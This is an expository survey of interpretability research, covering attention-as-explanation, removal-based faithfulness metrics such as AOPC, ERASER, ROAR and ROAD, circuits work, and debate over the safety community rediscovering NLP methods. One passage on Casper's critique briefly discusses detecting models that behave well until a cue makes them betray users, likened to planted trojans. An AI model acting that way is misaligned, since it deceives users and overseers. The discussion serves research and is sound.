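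"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposed stricter tests than those in "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019). One test retrained the network with equal attention on every word. On some datasets it did almost as well, so the network didn't need attention there, and its attention weights were unlikely to explain much. Another test trained the same network from different random starting points to see how much its attention varied by chance.

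Next, they trained complete networks to imitate the original's answers while paying attention to different words. The training objective was

$$\text{difference between answers} - \lambda \times \text{difference between attention weights}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the network to look elsewhere. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search, because a single set of network weights has to work for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter could still produce alternative attention, but they had much less freedom, and how much depended on the dataset.

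Their most interesting test put the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its context. This network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself. On most datasets, it did worse with weights from the networks trained to attend to different words. The original attention weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task, and the alternatives had usually lost some of it.

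The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention maps can be compatible with the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that an attention map can still be informative about the words, but not that it faithfully describes how the network reached a particular answer. Attention is hard to interpret partly because it applies to positions in the text. By the time a recurrent network computes its attention weights, the activation at "myself" may contain information from the whole review, including "waste", so a heat map that highlights "myself" doesn't show which word that information came from.

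Transformers have the same problem because their layers also mix information between words. Here too, a researcher needs ablation or patching to find out whether a prediction depended on what an attention head copied.

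## Measuring an explanation by deleting inputs (2015–2022)

Deleting a word that an explanation ranks as important should change the model's answer. Researchers built *removal-based metrics* on this idea. These metrics delete either the inputs ranked as important or all the others, then measure how much the output changes. They require no human participants and no known correct explanation for comparison, so a program can score thousands of explanations overnight.

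### Deleting pixels in order

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to judge heat maps without asking people which ones looked right. A heat map is meant to show what the classifier uses, which may not match human intuition. To recognise a handwritten 3, for example, a network may rely on the *absence* of strokes on the left, because strokes there would make it an 8. A map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible but doesn't show that the missing strokes matter.

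An earlier test called *pixel flipping* switched the pixels of a black-and-white image to their opposite value, starting with the ones the map ranked highest. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into squares 9 pixels wide and rank them by the map's scores.
2. Fill the highest-ranked square with random values.
3. Run the network again and record its score for the class it first predicted.
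4. Continue down the ranking for 100 squares, or about 16% of the image.

They summarised the result as the *area over the perturbation curve*:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the number of deletions, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and two deletions take it to 0.5 and then 0.3. The drops from the start are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which average 0.33. If deleting the same squares in the opposite order takes the score to 0.7 and then 0.3, the average drop is 0.27. Both orders end with the same image, but the first has a higher average drop because it starts with the more damaging square.

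Samek and colleagues used 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. LRP, which several of them had helped to invent, beat gradient maps and an older method called deconvolution on all three. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than a random ranking. The researchers suggested that this was because the network had been trained on a different collection, so the gradient described its behaviour on kinds of input it hadn't been properly trained for. The metric has a similar problem, because a photograph with squares of static in it is also unlike anything in the training data.

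Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, measured importance maps with two curves. *Deletion* sets pixels to a constant value, most important first, and plots how the class probability changes. *Insertion* starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score is the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Like Samek and colleagues, they didn't want to compare maps with human judgments. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a test based on a hand-drawn box around the car will penalise a map for correctly highlighting the road.

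They had trouble deciding what to put in place of the missing pixels. If the first region to appear on a plain background happens to be oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Blurring the background made this less likely, so they used it for insertion. Blurring didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier could often infer the missing details from the blur and the surroundings, so they replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, which made the classifier fail sooner.

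Which attribution method scores best also depends on whether the metric is insertion or deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours maps that spread importance widely, while deletion favours sharp ones. Its own method did best on deletion, and RISE, the method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with the two metrics, did best on insertion.

### Deleting words, or keeping only those words

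DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought both directions to text. Their benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. To test whether a model used the words $r$ that an explanation selects, they defined two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $m(x \setminus r)$ is its probability without the selected words, and $m(r)$ is its probability with only those words. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being negative. Without "waste of time" the probability is 0.4, and with those three words alone it is 0.8. Comprehensiveness is then 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1. High comprehensiveness is good, but, confusingly, so is *low* sufficiency. (Researchers later applied the same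 pair of scores to circuits, by ablating a network's components instead of deleting words.)

For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They also scored random selections, which are essential for interpreting the numbers. The table gives their results for film reviews. Its last column shows how well each method's ranking agrees with the passages people marked.

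| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Attention agreed best with people, which made it the more plausible explanation, but LIME scored better on both measures of faithfulness. On another dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the most attention had a worse sufficiency score than random words (0.583 against 0.487). Jain and Wallace, who had argued that attention is not explanation, both co-wrote ERASER.

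### When two causes do the same job

The two scores can contradict each other even when both are computed correctly. Take the model $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with both inputs equal to 1, let deletion set an input to 0, and suppose the explanation is "$x_1$". Deleting $x_1$ leaves $\max(0, 1) = 1$, and keeping only $x_1$ leaves $\max(1, 0) = 1$. The output stays the same in both cases, so the explanation does badly on the deletion score and well on the other. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$, both operations reduce the output to 0, and the results are reversed.

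| Model | Full output | Without $x_1$ | With only $x_1$ | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

For the maximum, $x_1$ is sufficient to produce the output but not necessary, while for the minimum it is necessary but not sufficient. A review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable" is like the maximum, since either word alone could be enough to produce the output. Whether "dreadful" was important then depends on whether the user wants to know which words were necessary or which were sufficient.

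Redundancy also makes scores hard to compare between models. With the maximum, the output stays at 1 after the first deletion and falls to 0 after the second, whichever input is deleted first, so no explanation can improve the deletion score. The results of Petsiuk and colleagues may show the same effect. They wrote that scores were better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16 because ResNet-50 is the better classifier, but their table supports this only for insertion. Deletion scores were better on VGG-16 for all four attribution methods. A network that can recognise a goldfish from a few pixels will get a better insertion score and a worse deletion score than a network that needs more pixels, even if the maps are equally accurate for both.

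### Missing information or a strange picture

Networks are not usually trained on photographs full of grey holes, so a network's score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the holes cover nothing that it used. This is the *out-of-distribution* objection. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) gives a version of it, reporting that scattered noise disturbed a network's predictions more than changes confined to the detailed region of an image. A map could therefore score well on a deletion test because its top pixels are scattered.

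Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

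Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map. They deleted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each percentage.

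They tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They also combined each method with three ways of pooling the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, for twelve methods in total. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps, *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares the scores before averaging them, and *VarGrad* takes their variance. With 90% of the pixels deleted, the three basic methods and their SmoothGrad versions did no better than a random ranking on any of the three datasets. The basic methods also did worse than an edge detector. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

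In Hooker and colleagues' table, guided backpropagation did slightly better than the random ranking on all three datasets when they deleted only 10% of the pixels, although they wrote that the basic methods did worse than random at every level of deletion.

They also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the top pixels and deleted the rest. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Ranking | Accuracy without the top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy with only the top 10% (higher is better) |
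|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The three basic methods do worse than chance at finding pixels to delete but better than chance at finding pixels to keep. VarGrad is the best method in the table on the first test and the worst on the second. Hooker and colleagues preferred the deletion test because it separated the methods more clearly, but the finding that popular methods are no better than random depends on that choice.

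### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues admitted that ROAR doesn't test the network that produced the maps, but argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), which used ROAR, notes that the test reveals more about which features matter in the dataset than about a particular model.

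Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show the value of retraining, and it also illustrates the problem. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried any information about the label. The researchers deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative numbers at the top. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held up until they began deleting the informative numbers. They concluded that only ROAR had revealed that the ranking was bad.

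But according to their formula for the data, all 16 numbers also contained the same random noise, in different amounts, so a model could use the "uninformative" numbers to cancel the noise. If $x_1$ is signal plus noise and $x_2$ is only noise, then $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal, and a model that relies on this subtraction will fail when somebody deletes $x_2$. The original model probably relied on the 12 uninformative numbers in this way. The new model could work without them by combining the four informative numbers, which mix signal and noise in different proportions. The ranking was therefore a bad guide to where the information was, but not obviously a bad guide to what the original model used, which is what matters to someone auditing a particular model.

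### Holes that give away the answer

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels were deleted. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it. But the deletion leaves a hole in the same place, and the retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map scores poorly.

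They split what a retrained network can learn into parts:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the *mask* that records which pixels are missing, $x'$ is the image after filling the holes, and $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third offsets it when the holes are hard to detect. If every hole is the same shade of grey, a network can find them all, so the third term vanishes and the information in the mask counts in full.

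The leak can be very large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% with the full photographs.

To make the deleted pixels harder to detect, they filled each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and added a little noise. They then compared eight attribution methods by deleting the most important pixels first and, separately, the least important first. With a constant fill, the two resulting rankings of the methods were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Among four versions of integrated gradients, SmoothGrad went from last place to first when the most important pixels were deleted first, while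 SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done well for Hooker and colleagues, came last.

The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings of the methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were deleted first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues called the version without retraining *ROAD*, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR.

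ROAD still doesn't settle which map is best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that processing finished maps without using the model or the data often improved their ROAR scores, even though such processing can't add information about the model. It traced the improvement to a bias in favour of blurry masks and found the same pattern in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM on ROAR and that smoothing the maps closed the gap. Smoothing probably helps because the whole object is then deleted, whereas scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels that show nearly the same thing.

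### Teaching the model to cope with gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the usual objection was too weak. If a researcher replaces some words and a trained model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the fall. A model whose training included such texts might have reacted differently, but it would have been another model.

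Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but a score measured by deleting inputs can mostly reflect chance. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every test input becomes the same symbol, which the model never saw while learning the task, so its answer depends largely on arbitrary things such as its random starting weights. If the model happens to give the symbol a 50% probability of being negative, a word it rates 95% negative gets an importance of 0.45. If different starting weights had led it to give the symbol 90%, the same word would get 0.05.

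Hase and colleagues therefore trained the model to handle missing words. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing words. Unlike ROAR, this method lets a researcher test single explanations of the very model that people will use. But it doesn't help with existing models that weren't trained this way.

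They also searched directly for the words that gave the best scores on these metrics. When every method had the same amount of compute, only their new search procedure consistently beat random search, while LIME and integrated gradients did not. This result either counts heavily against the popular methods or suggests that high scores are a poor goal. The second possibility matters more once developers train for the scores, as *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) does by including the insertion and deletion metrics in the training objective. A better score may then show only that the model has learned to react to deletions in the desired way.

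### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Removal-based metrics assume a particular idea of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the ways researchers evaluate it:

- *Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.* ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS shows how this can fail.
- *A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons about them similarly.* Researchers rely on this when they expect two nearly identical images to have nearly identical maps.
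- *Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.* Removal-based metrics lean on this, and $\max(x_1, x_2)$ violates it because the effect of deleting $x_1$ depends on whether $x_2$ is present.

ERASER includes systems that seem to avoid the issue by design, because one part selects a few words and another classifies the text using only those words. DeYoung and colleagues considered the selected words inherently faithful and didn't measure their faithfulness, but Madsen and colleagues quote Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. For example, the first part could classify a review as negative and select a comma to signal this. If the second part learned this code, it would use only the comma as evidence, although the comma explains nothing about the review.

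Jacovi and Goldberg also thought researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because that standard may be unrealistically high. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will probably be wrong somewhere, and under a yes-or-no standard one error is enough to reject it. Rudin had used much the same reasoning against post hoc explanations. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a method that is reliable for short reviews but not long ones is still useful for the short ones, provided that its users know this limit.

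DeYoung and colleagues cited this proposal, and their scores are continuous. But LIME's comprehensiveness score of 0.187 on film reviews means little without the score for random words, which was 0.058.

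## A separate safety-oriented community and the charge of rediscovery (2020–2024)

The failures of saliency maps also hurt the reputation of other interpretability work. Shortly before Chris Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", as Olah recalled in a 2024 social media post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce. He called his work "mechanistic" so that sceptics like this colleague would see that it was quite different from saliency maps and reconsider it. When he started OpenAI's interpretability team, he also used the term for its goal of understanding "how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms".

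Olah had been milder about saliency maps in print. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which he co-wrote in 2018, lists them among "impoverished interfaces" that leave much of the value of the underlying techniques unused. This criticism concerns how little the maps show rather than whether they are accurate.

### Circuits as natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying neural networks as biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: the basic units of a network are *features*, which are directions in its activations and often single neurons; weights connect features into circuits; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

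Their best example was a family of neurons in Inception V1 that detect curves, each at a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's grew. The weights leading into such a neuron from earlier curve detectors were arranged in a curve. The researchers then set a network's weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called this "a very high standard for understanding systems".

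Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, told vision researchers that reverse engineering a network "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". He reported in his slides that his team understood quite well about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in the network they studied. To check that they weren't fooling themselves, they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify animals facing that way.

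Olah and colleagues knew that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate interpretability. Machine-learning researchers wanted benchmarks, and specialists in human-computer interaction wanted user studies. The team proposed a third standard, taken from natural science, of making falsifiable claims about a network. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. This standard didn't require the tests on people that Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for, because a claim about weights can be true even if it helps nobody. The drawback, as the team admitted, was that claims about circuits are much smaller in scope than claims about a model's behaviour.

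### Leavitt and Morcos on claims that can fail

Seven months later, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, asked the whole field to meet the same standard. They built on Lipton and on Doshi-Velez and Kim, but concentrated on how researchers test claims rather than on what "interpretability" means. They argued that researchers formed intuitions from striking examples and too often did not test them. As an analogy, they used the bell curve. In one dimension, its values cluster around the centre, but in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all points drawn from the same distribution lie about 32 units from the centre, so intuitions from the simple case can mislead in the complicated one.

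Their first case study was saliency maps. Their second was research on single neurons, including Olah's. They gave several reasons for caution:

- A neuron may respond to images of random static, yet a search for its ideal image may produce a plain grey square.
- One language model had a well-known neuron that tracked whether a review was positive, but deleting it barely affected the model's ability to detect sentiment.
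- Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond to particular classes. The networks did well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

Like ROAR, the last experiment studies newly trained networks, so it can't show what an existing network uses its selective neurons for. But Leavitt and Morcos had a good reason to retrain. Deleting a neuron from a finished network shows only how that network performs without a neuron it was trained with, not whether it needed to learn that neuron.

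They showed how to strengthen a weak hypothesis in steps:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | Finding them doesn't show that the network needs them |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective neurons should reduce accuracy | It makes a causal prediction that could fail |
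| Strong | Deleting curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on combinations of neurons, deleting those should do more damage | It tests two explanations against each other |

Leavitt and Morcos listed *Zoom In* among works that support their claims only with visualisation or other qualitative evidence. This was unfair to the work on curves, which included handwritten weights, and removing the right-facing detector was a test of at least the average kind. The criticism fits other parts of *Zoom In* better. *Zoom In* calls synthetic images and example photographs "already quite a strong argument" that a neuron detects dog heads, and it leaves testing the dog-head circuit by editing its weights to a later article. Olah did acknowledge critics in his slides, which cite earlier work by Morcos as part of "a skeptical literature"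 on neurons.

The two groups disagreed more clearly about quantification. Leavitt and Morcos warned that a hypothesis may be impossible to refute if it can't be quantified. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, which Olah's team later published at Anthropic, answers that a young field doesn't yet know which summary statistics to trust, and that numbers can hide the structure researchers are looking for. Research on saliency maps supports both sides, because people misjudged the maps by eye and pure noise scored highest on the similarity metric SSIM.

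The demand for falsifiable claims has lasted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that causal and mechanistic work meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard more often than other interpretability research, and that its hypotheses range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. But it adds that a real test needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and a clear criterion for failure, and that current causal methods often lack these.

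### From vision to language, and from journals to forums

Circuits were a real departure in computer vision, where most interpretability research dealt with saliency. But Olah and several colleagues moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the start of the Transformer Circuits Thread to December 2021 and its report on induction heads to March 2022.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been looking inside language models since about 2016. They trained probes, studied neurons and attention heads, and sometimes tested their findings by intervention. They had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020, so work that was new for vision models was much less new for language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe still consider the induction-head research an advance, because it explained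 how two heads work together, while earlier work had described heads one at a time.

Many newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. A forum post about *Zoom In* had welcomed the paper's claims as a foundation for others to build on.

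The safety community had reasons besides convenience to avoid conferences. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared that the findings would help others build more dangerous AI, though others wanted more contact with academics. The main NLP conferences also had preprint rules, since relaxed, that discouraged submissions. Newcomers who saw no NLP researchers on the forums may have concluded that those researchers weren't interested, but many didn't know that people were discussing the subject there.

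By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, "mechanistic interpretability" had four meanings:

1. *Narrow technical*: explaining a model by causal mechanisms inside it.
2. *Broad technical*: any research that describes a model's internals.
3. *Narrow cultural*: any research by the community that grew up around the term.
4. *Broad cultural*: any interpretability research, especially on language models.

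Suppose an NLP researcher from outside that community trains a probe to detect nouns in layer 5, without intervening on the model. The study is mechanistic in the second and fourth senses but not in the first or third. Some researchers want an even narrower technical meaning that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone wouldn't qualify, because they explain only part of that path.

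The third meaning describes authors rather than methods. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the new community, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe also sort work by its lead authors' backgrounds and networks when they compare the communities, so the charge of rediscovery is partly about which researchers talk to each other.

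### The charge from outside and inside

NLP researchers complained publicly once the new community began to publish at conferences. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed one paper on controlling language models but said it ignored about five years of work on the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the newcomers often reinvented methods and rediscovered findings, and they think the division between the communities wastes effort.

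Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, made a similar case in 2023, arguing that the safety community was cutting itself off from useful methods. He had heard people advise junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. He had also co-written a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, and only four of its 21 subsections drew substantially on work by safety researchers.

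Casper listed several cases in which he thought safety researchers had renamed or repeated existing work:

- To explain a network as an algorithm, a researcher has to work out a program that matches it. Computer scientists already study how to generate programs automatically, and know how hard it is for large problems.
- The safety community's work on "superposition" overlaps with an older literature on "entanglement".
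- Finding a model that behaves well until some cue makes it betray its users is nearly the same technical problem as finding a *trojan*, a hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model.
- A 2022 method for detecting when a model says something false, called contrast-consistent search, was a kind of probe, but the paper that introduced it didn't discuss earlier research on probing.

He also criticised mechanistic research for choosing convenient examples, studying toy models, relying on enormous human effort and accomplishing few useful tasks. He asked why safety researchers did so little to build models that were easier to understand. OpenAI later attempted this with weight-sparse transformers. His arguments drew on Lipton, Rudin, Krishnan, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, so by 2023 the early critiques had at least one advocate in the new community.

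Some readers agreed with him and added another example. Safety researchers had developed *causal scrubbing*, which tests whether a proposed explanation accounts for a network's behaviour, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues had published a closely related theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network.

Others thought his parallels were too loose. One reader replied that mechanistic interpretability might require program synthesis, but that this was far from obvious. The same reader added that theories built on toy problems have often helped scientists solve real ones. Another objected that deception is harder to define than a trojan. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when a trigger appears, but whether a model is deceptive depends on its reasoning, and its outputs may not change so sharply.

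Another, more general defence was that two groups can study the same subject in different words without doing the same technical work, and that presenting an idea in a new way, or even starting from scratch, can help a field. On this view, Casper needed to show that someone had claimed a result as new when a particular earlier paper already contained it, not just that citations were missing. Casper answered that the different vocabularies had confused him personally, and that the literature on entanglement had produced useful methods that the safety community lacked.

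The defenders were right to ask for specific cases. Newcomers may have lost little by not reading the earlier work if their methods merely sound like the older ones, but if the methods perform the same calculation, the earlier literature could have saved them from repeating its mistakes. Four cases show how much the loss varies.

### Superposition and entanglement

*Zoom In* used "polysemantic" for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. It used "superposition" for the way a network spreads one feature over neurons that mainly do something else, which presumably lets it represent more features than it has neurons.

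A network with only two neurons can store three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{car} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{dog} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{boat} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation and that feature's direction, then applies ReLU. If the image contains only a car, the result is 1 for the car and −½ for the other two, which ReLU turns into 0. If it contains a car and a dog, the activations add up to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and the results for the car and the dog are both only ½. The scheme therefore works best when the features rarely appear together.

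Some of this vocabulary was older. Bengio and colleagues described "entangled" representations in 2012, and Arora and colleagues used "superposition" in 2016 to describe the vectors of words with several meanings. Olah and colleagues wrote that making polysemantic neurons readable was "essentially the problem studied in the literature of disentangling representations", though they thought that literature focused on known features in generative models. Casper objected that this acknowledgement was a single sentence with no citation.

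The sentence shows that they knew others had already identified the problem. They also added a finding from Inception V1, in which one layer had a clean car detector and the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The network had separated the two concepts before mixing them, which suggested that the mixing served a purpose. Casper's complaint about needless new terminology is therefore stronger than any claim that they had nothing new to say. He also acknowledged that the team discussed related work much more thoroughly in 2022.

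### Activation patching and causal mediation

The closest match is between activation patching and *causal mediation analysis*, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ a changed input, $m$ an activation inside the network and $f$ the output. One standard quantity is the indirect effect:

$$\text{indirect effect} = f\big(x,\, m(x')\big) - f\big(x,\, m(x)\big)$$

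Activation patching measures what statisticians call an indirect effect. If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.58.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first uses of activation patching on neural networks to 2020, when Vig and colleagues used causal mediation to study gender bias in language models and Geiger and colleagues studied how networks handle logical relations between sentences. Nanda's 2022 guide credited the method to a later paper by Meng and colleagues, which used it to locate and edit facts in a GPT model. Nanda classed the method as mechanistic, but not that paper.

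Belinkov was an author of both the 2020 paper on gender bias and the 2022 paper on facts, so the method probably wasn't rediscovered independently. It reached the new community without credit for its first use. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, which would have left newcomers little chance of finding the earlier papers.

Mechanistic researchers later returned to gradients as well. *Attribution patching* saves time by estimating the effect of a patch without running it:

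$$f\big(x, m(x')\big) - f\big(x, m(x)\big) \approx \big(m(x') - m(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial m}$$

This is essentially gradient times input, measured from a baseline and applied to an activation, and it can fail in the same way. If the output has levelled off, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ does at $x=2$, the gradient is zero and the estimate misses an effect that real patching would find. Olah had chosen the word "mechanistic" to separate his work from saliency methods, but Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the community has since given up that distinction.

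### Sparse codes before sparse autoencoders

In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers published methods for turning word vectors into sparse, readable ones. A *word vector* is a list of numbers that represents a word, and its individual entries usually have no clear meaning. A sparse version has only a few active entries, so people have a better chance of working out what each one means. Sparse autoencoders for language models, which became popular in 2023, share this aim.

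Sparse autoencoders decompose a transformer's activations rather than traditional word vectors. A traditional word vector is the same wherever the word appears, so "bank" has one vector for both rivers and money. A transformer's activation at "bank" depends on the sentence, so a sparse autoencoder can give the two uses different features. Researchers can also change a feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes. But such tests require substantial resources, and Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders when researchers skip the tests.

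In 2023 Shauli Ravfogel criticized a post for acknowledging little earlier work, though most of its claims, apart from its use of an autoencoder, had appeared before. He called this "not atypical". Sparse coding was certainly an older idea in NLP, but calling sparse autoencoders a rediscovery would require more evidence. Ravfogel's complaint concerns one post, and the methods' similarity doesn't show whether the people who developed sparse autoencoders had read the earlier papers.

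### Steering vectors and word arithmetic

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues popularised the discovery that arithmetic on word vectors can capture analogies. A simplified example uses two numbers per word, one for gender and one for royalty:

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (1,1) - (1,0) + (-1,0) = (-1,1) = \text{queen}$$

A *steering vector* applies the same idea to a running model. A researcher might subtract the activations for hostile text from those for friendly text, then add the difference to the model's activations as it writes, to try to make its answer friendlier. Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022. Turner and colleagues, from the safety community, published a version "without optimization" in 2023.

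Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering back to word-vector arithmetic, which they say "left clear marks" on it. Steering was new in that it had to change a model's behaviour, whereas the earlier arithmetic only had to find the right word in a list. This matters because critics had shown that many interesting properties of word vectors didn't predict how models performed on other tasks. However, a change in behaviour doesn't prove that a steering vector represents the concept it is labelled with.

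Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the new community for the field's growth and popularity. They note that it still uses attention patterns to explain behaviour, as earlier NLP work did, but more often backs these explanations with causal tests. This partly supports the claim that the newcomers raised the standard of evidence, but many earlier studies of neurons had also used interventions, and much self-described mechanistic research rarely mentions causality.

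The boundary between the groups has also weakened. NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for it, and people from both communities now speak at the same workshops. When Sharkey and colleagues set out the field's open problems in January 2025, Casper, Geiger and Nanda were all co-authors.

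## Measuring a circuit by ablating components (2022–2026)

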